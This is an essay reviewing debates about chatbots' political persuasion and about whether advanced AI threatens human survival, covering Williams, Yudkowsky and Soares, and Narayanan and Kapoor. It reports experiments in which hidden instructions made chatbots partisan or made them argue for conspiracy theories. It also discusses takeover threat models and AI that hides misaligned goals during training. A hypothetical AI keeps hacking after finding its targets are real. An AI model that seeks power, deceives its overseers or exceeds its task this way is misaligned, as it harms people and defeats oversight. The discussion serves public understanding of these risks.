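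Williams expects the effect only "at the margin", and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to voters' wishes would do much more to reduce right-wing populism. Hvylya also quotes him calling the thesis "highly speculative" and saying that it rests mostly on his own extensive use of chatbots. That is weak evidence, because a philosopher looking for accurate answers may have very different conversations from someone looking for agreement.

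### Owners, flattery and dissent

Roper objects that chatbots replace media owners with AI companies that have even less interest in challenging the powerful. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, similarly warns that if a few companies control the models everyone uses, they will be able to filter what people learn. Matthews finds it reassuring that even Musk's chatbot, Grok, does not repeat Musk's politics. But Grok behaved this way on one occasion, and an owner can change a model's instructions at any time.

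One experiment shows how easily this could work. GeekWire reports that researchers asked 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats for their views on obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Participants then discussed the subjects with ChatGPT. For some of them, the researchers secretly added an instruction to every message, such as to respond as a radical left Democrat. PsyPost reports that the biased versions significantly influenced people's opinions. The researchers had picked subjects on which few people hold firm views, so the result is weaker evidence about abortion or immigration.

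Chatbots can also slant opinion when nobody tells them to. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes research in which ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events influenced readers' social and political views. Dolan (2026) notes that this can happen even when the facts are accurate. The finding supports Williams's claim that chatbots move opinion, but he would call a selective summary of true facts misleading if it appeared in a newspaper.

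Matthews worries most about flattery, since a chatbot that agrees with everything can encourage delusions. He guesses that this affects a minority of users after very long conversations, and that the threat of lawsuits will push companies to fix it, but he admits he doesn't know. Williams's theory of rationalization markets gives another reason for concern. If audiences pay pundits to justify what they already believe, some would presumably pay for a chatbot that did the same. Customers also want help with their work, which may reward accuracy, but a company could offer both an accurate chatbot and a partisan one at little extra cost, since a hidden instruction was enough to make ChatGPT partisan in the experiment.

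A shared picture of reality can also be bad. Matthews recalls that in 1961 the head of CBS fired Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who protested against segregation in the American South. A few years later Smith could have said the same things on air without trouble. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026), which is broadly optimistic about chatbots, adds that the consensus of the network television era helped the American government wage a war based on lies.

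In 2024, Williams presented AI that locks in establishment narratives as a more serious worry than AI disinformation. In 2026 he predicts a similar shift but mostly welcomes it as a correction to social media. He still accepts that chatbots might reduce the diversity of opinion and that this could be dangerous.

### How far chatbots change minds

Much of the evidence that chatbots can correct false beliefs comes from the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. In their 2024 experiments, people described a conspiracy theory they believed, and a version of GPT-4 argued against it with evidence relevant to their reasons for believing it. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach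 to theories about events that are still developing.

The same researchers then joined others to test whether AI could do the reverse. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued either for the theory or against it, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. The average changes were:

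| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The chatbots were not consistently more persuasive when arguing for the truth unless the researchers required them to use only accurate information. Even then, GPT-4o could slightly raise belief in the conspiracy theory by choosing accurate but misleading facts. GPT-5.2 was the exception among the models allowed to invent evidence. When asked to argue for the theory, it usually refused or argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points. Williams had cited GPT-4's reluctance to attack vaccines as a sign of the establishment's advantage. Such reluctance seems to depend heavily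 on the model, since the standard GPT-4o tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations.

Some results were more encouraging. A second conversation correcting the false claims brought belief below where it had started. Participants also wrote mock social media posts, and arguments against a theory changed what they were willing to share much more than arguments for it did. People may be more careful when their reputation is at stake, as Mercier and Williams would expect.

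*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on ordinary political questions. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues, then compared their opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. Models told simply to be as persuasive as they could moved opinion by 8.3 points out of 100, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than a point, which supports sceptics of personal targeting.

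The models that gave the most information were also less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. But the false claims may be a by-product rather than a cause of the persuasion, because one model told to invent evidence made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

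These experiments also weaken Williams's claim about the establishment's superior AI. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several replies, which raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024. A propagandist therefore doesn't need the best model or its maker's permission.

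In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with expert persuaders. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and it beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points. Its advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length, which cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

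Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people whose conversation partner had made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel lied to. This poses a problem for the view that listeners are naturally vigilant. They may be good at weighing an argument, but they can't check 37 claims in a typical 14-minute chat.

Changing opinions is also different from changing what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The instructions to the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Williams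 often reassures readers that disinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it, but these results suggest that a persuasive source can still get those people to act.

### Whether the two essays fit together

In 2024 Williams argued that persuasion is extremely hard, and in 2026 he argued that chatbots will shift public opinion. The two claims are compatible if the hard part is getting people to listen. The experiments removed that obstacle by paying participants to have the conversation, and many changed their minds. In the experiment that compared AI with debaters and fundraisers, 48% of people who had initially opposed the position supported it after talking to AI.

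When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If one voter in twenty had such a conversation and reacted as the participants did, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.6 points that day and 0.1 points several months later. Votes may also be harder to move than views on policy. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

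Williams was right that a propagandist with a clever chatbot still has to find an audience, and that persuasion fades. He was wrong to suggest that people are very hard to persuade once they are paying attention. By 2026, political campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI to hold text conversations with voters, but they still had to get strangers to reply.

Popular chatbots don't have this problem. Hundreds of millions of people use them every week and bring their own questions. These users also return, which might make up for the fading, though researchers have yet to test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. This is the best reason to expect chatbots to influence opinion where propaganda bots would fail.

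It doesn't show that the influence will favour experts. If false claims persuade about as well as true ones, chatbots will move people towards expert opinion only while the companies that make them want accurate answers. Williams's optimism therefore depends mostly on his argument about commercial incentives. That argument is fairly strong while several companies compete for customers who can compare answers, but much weaker if a government can pressure all the companies at once, or if enough customers prefer a chatbot that takes their side.

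## Whether advanced AI threatens human survival

Propaganda and slanted chatbots are dangers that come from how people use AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, worry about AI that nobody, including its builders, could control. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every cognitive task, would kill literally everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky has put the chance at 99.5%, and Soares says it is above 95%.

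Williams responded to the book in Conspicuous Cognition's *AI Sessions #1* (September 2025), a conversation with his co-host Henry Shevlin, a philosopher and associate director of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. They compared the book with the view that AI is a "normal technology", and Williams returned to several of the disputed questions in later episodes.

### The argument of the book

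Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, an introduction from the University of Texas, quotes the book's central claim. It concerns any superintelligence that anyone builds "using anything remotely like current techniques". The claim sets no date, and it leaves open whether some very different method might be safe. In its strongest form, the argument goes like this:

1. Developers grow AI more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the AI's outputs score well, and nobody can read off from those numbers what the AI is aiming at.
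2. Rewarding good behaviour doesn't reliably produce the goal behind it. Evolution favoured humans who passed on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. Many different goals could make an AI behave well in training, and they may lead to very different behaviour once it has new options.
3. AI that can finish long, difficult tasks will act as if it wants things, because it has to keep working towards a target when something gets in the way. Companies train for this persistence because customers pay for it.
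4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. An AI wouldn't need to hate people to take the energy and materials they live on, and few of the goals it might have would be best served by keeping people alive and free.
5. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess program without predicting its moves.
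6. Humanity would get only one attempt. Developers can test their safety methods on AI that is too weak to take over, but the methods then have to work the first time on AI that could.

They conclude that governments should agree to stop the race to superintelligence and enforce the agreement. The argument doesn't require AI to be conscious or malicious. Its steps also support one another, so a critic can't refute it just by showing that today's chatbots seem friendly, because according to step 2, AI with the wrong goals would behave that way too.

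### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the rival view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat AI as a tool that could transform society, but gradually, as electricity did. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to rearrange buildings and working practices. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays between the invention of an AI method and its effects on the economy. The longest delays, they expect, will be where mistakes are dangerous, since hospitals and power companies have strong reasons to be careful.

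Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what an AI can do from the power people give it. An organisation can limit an AI's access, monitor its actions and keep a way to shut it down, even if nobody fully understands its goals. An AI that misreads instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would probably fail at smaller jobs first, so few people would trust it with a large one. They therefore want society to become better at withstanding accidents and misuse. They oppose policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few people or organisations.

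Some evidence suggests that adoption is slow. On the Conspicuous Cognition Podcast in June 2026, the political scientist Alexander Kustov cited a survey by the AI company Anthropic of about 1,200 quantitative social scientists. Only around 20% used AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and running code on their own. Williams called the figure "crazy", given how useful he thinks these tools are. Low use of tools he considers so useful fits the normal-technology view, which implies that useful technology can go unused for a long time.

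But slow adoption offers less protection if the danger begins inside an AI company. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues that Williams and Shevlin also cite, AI speeds up AI research and superintelligence arrives before most of the economy has adapted, so hospitals' caution about using AI would make no difference.

### Where Williams stands

Williams told Shevlin in March 2026 that he was "not that sympathetic" to much of the "doomer discourse" among rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. He called this a substantive disagreement, and said the rationalists at least understood the technology. He was much more critical of educated people who still dismissed chatbots as "fancy autocomplete".

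In an episode on consciousness in autumn 2025, Williams said that silicon-based systems would probably reach forms of intelligence "far more complex and impressive" than biological ones. He used to expect much slower progress. His Cambridge thesis, finished in 2018, used deep learning to explain how the mind represents the world, but concluded that the approach would not work for the higher abilities associated with language. At the time, he also thought that really intelligent AI was decades away. He moved to research on belief and misinformation, and four years later OpenAI released ChatGPT. He now calls his forecast a "catastrophic error".

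By March 2026 he had shortened his forecasts again, after a few months in which AI agents improved quickly. He had given one agent a chaotic folder of notes and drafts for his next book, and within about 20 minutes it organised the folder and summarised the project, identifying possible weaknesses. Williams still thought there was "massive uncertainty", because excitement about earlier breakthroughs had faded once people got used to them, and because AI companies might not earn enough to cover their spending. But he expected AI to be radically transformative over the next couple of decades.

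The danger Williams brings up most readily is political. He told Andy Masley, who writes about AI and the environment, that he was "personally pretty pessimistic" about whether liberal democracy could survive advanced AI. In March he asked whether a few unrepresentative people at private companies should control such a powerful technology. He was responding to a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the American military use its AI, Claude, for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He had no sympathy for the Trump administration's retaliation against the company, but he thought the question of democratic control remained.

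His reading list for the first episode includes *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without any AI seizing power. Governments and businesses have had to consider ordinary people's interests partly because they need people's work, and AI could remove that need. This argument is compatible with the view of AI as a normal technology, and it doesn't depend on a superintelligence winning a war. It also complicates the remedy Yudkowsky and Soares propose, because people would need to watch any government strong enough to police all advanced AI.

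### Whether intelligence brings power

The fifth step of the doom argument assumes that a sufficiently intelligent AI could defeat humanity. *The Secret of Our Success* by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, which Conspicuous Cognition cites, gives a reason to doubt this. Henrich argues that humans came to dominate the planet by accumulating knowledge over generations, and much less through individual intelligence. European explorers starved in places where local people lived well, because the explorers didn't know how to find and prepare the food around them. A brilliant AI on a server might similarly lack the knowledge it would need to defeat humanity.

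Williams also doubts that one scale can measure intelligence. He told Masley that he disliked comparisons with "human level" and preferred to think of AI as "a kind of alien intelligence", superhuman at some things and nowhere near humans at others. He had some sympathy for sceptics who keep changing their tests. An AI that passes a test meant to require real understanding may have that understanding, or the test may have been poor.

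Yudkowsky and Soares have a good reply to Henrich, which is that AI learns from a large share of what people have written, so it doesn't start out ignorant like a stranded explorer. Developers can run many copies at once, and the copies could share what they learn much faster than people teach one another. If human power comes from pooling knowledge, AI may be very good at acquiring power.

AI's uneven abilities are also limited reassurance, since an AI could be dangerous without being good at everything. In April 2026 Anthropic was withholding its model Claude Mythos from the public because it could help with cyberattacks. AI had also become more persuasive than elite debaters, though the effects faded. An AI with such skills could gain access to computers, money and human helpers.

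Still, a lot of practical knowledge isn't written down, and new technology usually requires experiments that take time however clever the planner is. This makes a sudden takeover by an AI with no physical resources less likely than the chess comparison suggests, because a chess program already knows all the rules. These limits offer less protection over ten or twenty years, because companies themselves will probably connect AI to laboratories and factories in that time. Henrich's work is therefore a reason to expect the danger to develop more slowly, but not to rule it out.

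### Whether AI would want to harm anyone

The psychologist Steven Pinker, whose *Enlightenment Now* is another of the episode's sources, thinks people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He argues that humans have both because they evolved through competition, but an AI built to solve problems would have no reason to acquire that desire.

Williams raised a related possibility in April 2026, while discussing AI welfare with the philosopher Robert Long. He said that animals care about survival because evolution shaped them to, and that it is unclear why predicting text and then learning from rewards would make an AI care about anything. He added that he didn't necessarily believe this. In an earlier episode, he had described ChatGPT as lacking most of the "motivational profile" he associates with people.

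Yudkowsky and Soares, however, argue that an AI wouldn't need a human desire for power to seek it, because power is useful for whatever else the AI is trying to do. A chess program has no feelings about its queen, but it protects the queen because losing it makes winning harder. An AI could also understand perfectly well what its makers intended without pursuing it, just as people can understand that evolution favoured having children and still decide not to have any.

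Williams seems to accept an important part of this. In May 2026 Shevlin suggested that any sufficiently intelligent mind would benefit from such things as creative expression and self-discovery. Williams replied that nothing about being intelligent makes these worth pursuing, and that Shevlin values them because of the kind of creature he is. If that is right, intelligence alone wouldn't make an AI care about human beings either. An AI will have whatever goals its training gives it, so his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about whether developers can reliably choose those goals.

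Long's nonprofit, Eleos AI, tested Claude Mythos before its limited release. The model mostly answered questions about its identity and consciousness as Anthropic's written guidance for its character intended. But it also said it preferred complex and creative tasks, then did not favor complex tasks over simple ones when testers let it choose. Long suspects that its training to be helpful outweighed the preference it described. Some of Anthropic's own results were inconsistent with his, so he wants to investigate further. If he is right, asking an AI about its goals is a poor way to find out what they are. That would make it harder to distinguish superficial helpfulness from deeper, unintended motives, a subject that came up in Soares's appearance on Clearer Thinking.

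An AI could also do harm without a hidden goal. Suppose a company tests an AI's hacking skills in what the testers believe is a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up has left the AI connected to the internet. The AI finds signs that its targets are real but carries on and breaks into another company's computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call this imaginary case an ordinary industrial accident, since people made the mistake and the AI wasn't seeking power. But the case shows why Pinker's point is only partly reassuring. An AI with no wish to dominate could still do damage by persisting with a task when it should stop, and according to the third step of the argument, companies train AIs to persist.

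Even a real accident of this kind would be far from proof that a more capable AI would try to disempower humanity. An AI that ignores a warning while doing its assigned job is very different from one that secretly gathers resources for a goal of its own. Long's results give some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that it is hard to know what an AI is pursuing, but are much less relevant to their claim that almost any error would be fatal.

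### How far to trust an argument without precedent

Nobody has ever observed a superintelligence, so the argument has to rely on analogies and a chain of plausible steps. Such a chain can be less probable than it seems. If the six steps were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 26%. To reach Soares's 95%, each step would need a probability of about 99%.

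The calculation is a bit unfair to the book, because the steps aren't independent and people could die in ways that don't require all six. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably wrong to be so certain, but they could be badly overconfident and still be right that building superintelligence is far too dangerous, since hardly anyone would board a plane with a 26% chance of crashing.

Williams has a general reason to distrust this kind of reasoning, having become disillusioned during his doctorate with philosophers who argue from intuition without empirical evidence. He wants philosophy to stay close to empirical research. When he and Shevlin discussed whether it was time to panic about AI, Williams said panic is generally unproductive. He accepted that people have good reason to worry, but thought fear is useful only when it is based on an accurate understanding of the technology. Shevlin was more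 alarmed, and joked that the time to panic had been five years earlier.

Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that waiting for direct evidence is too dangerous, because if the first AI able to defeat humanity does so, there will be no second case to learn from. This is a serious point, but someone with a bad argument for a different catastrophe could make it too, so it can't replace evidence that the earlier steps in their argument are true.

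Developers can partly test those steps on weaker AI. If models increasingly resisted being shut down, or acquired resources their tasks didn't require, the doom argument would become considerably stronger. If training methods kept producing the intended goals as models became more capable, the argument would become weaker, though some doubt would remain because of step 6.

Given his own record, Williams needs better support for his doubts about AI doom than the lack of a precedent. He has said that when he underestimated deep learning in 2018, the scepticism of Pinker and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus strongly influenced him. No machine could yet handle language as ChatGPT later did, and he gave that fact too much weight as a guide to the future. That mistake about the speed of progress doesn't make him wrong about extinction, which depends on AI's goals and power as well as its ability.

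### Conscious machines and willing servants

An AI could be dangerous without feeling anything, so the podcast mostly treats consciousness as a separate subject. Williams and his guests use "consciousness" to mean subjective experience, such as what it is like to feel pain or see red. Williams is a computational functionalist, so he thinks the right kind of information processing would produce consciousness, whether in neurons or in silicon.

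The neuroscientist Anil Seth, a colleague of his at Sussex, disagrees. On the Conspicuous Cognition Podcast in February 2026, Seth argued that consciousness may depend on being alive, so AI could become extremely intelligent and still have no experiences. He also argued that giving legal protection to AI that isn't conscious may make it harder to switch off when it misbehaves.

In May 2026 Williams put the chance that a leading chatbot was conscious at 20%. Shevlin put it at 5 to 10% but predicted that the public would increasingly treat AI as conscious whatever scientists concluded. Williams said his figure came mostly from uncertainty about what consciousness is, combined with his functionalism and the sophistication of current models. A month earlier, he had told Long that he found it less plausible that AI was conscious in a way that mattered morally, which he suggested might require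 it to care about what happened to it. Long answered that Claude at least behaves as though it cares about helping people, and that an AI might have experiences very different from an animal's.

If AI can care about things, developers have to decide what it should care about. Long had discussed the possibility of AI that truly loves being helpful, and Shevlin wrote an essay about this called "The House Elf Problem", after the servants in Harry Potter. Shevlin thinks there would be something wrong with creating such minds and keeping them as servants for ever, though he accepts their servitude as a temporary safety measure. He compared creating them to raising children to enjoy only bread. The children may be perfectly happy with their meals, but they miss most of the pleasure that food could have given them.

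Williams was more sympathetic to the idea of willing servants. He pointed out that the children in Shevlin's example could have enjoyed other food, so their parents deprived them of something. An AI whose deepest goal was to help people would not have a hidden wish for independence that its makers had suppressed. He also denied that it would necessarily feel less pleasure, since a mind with a single goal might enjoy achieving it as intensely as a mind with many. He admitted he had never thought about the topic before and didn't really trust his intuitions.

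His reply is strongest if training creates an AI's goals from nothing. Shevlin objected that developers start with a model that has a wide range of tendencies, then narrow them with rewards. Williams doubted that a model has any real goals before that second stage, but said he lacked the technical knowledge to settle the question. They had also agreed to set aside whether developers could build an AI that truly loved to serve. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody knows how to do this, and that an AI that only acted like a willing servant during training would be the most dangerous kind.
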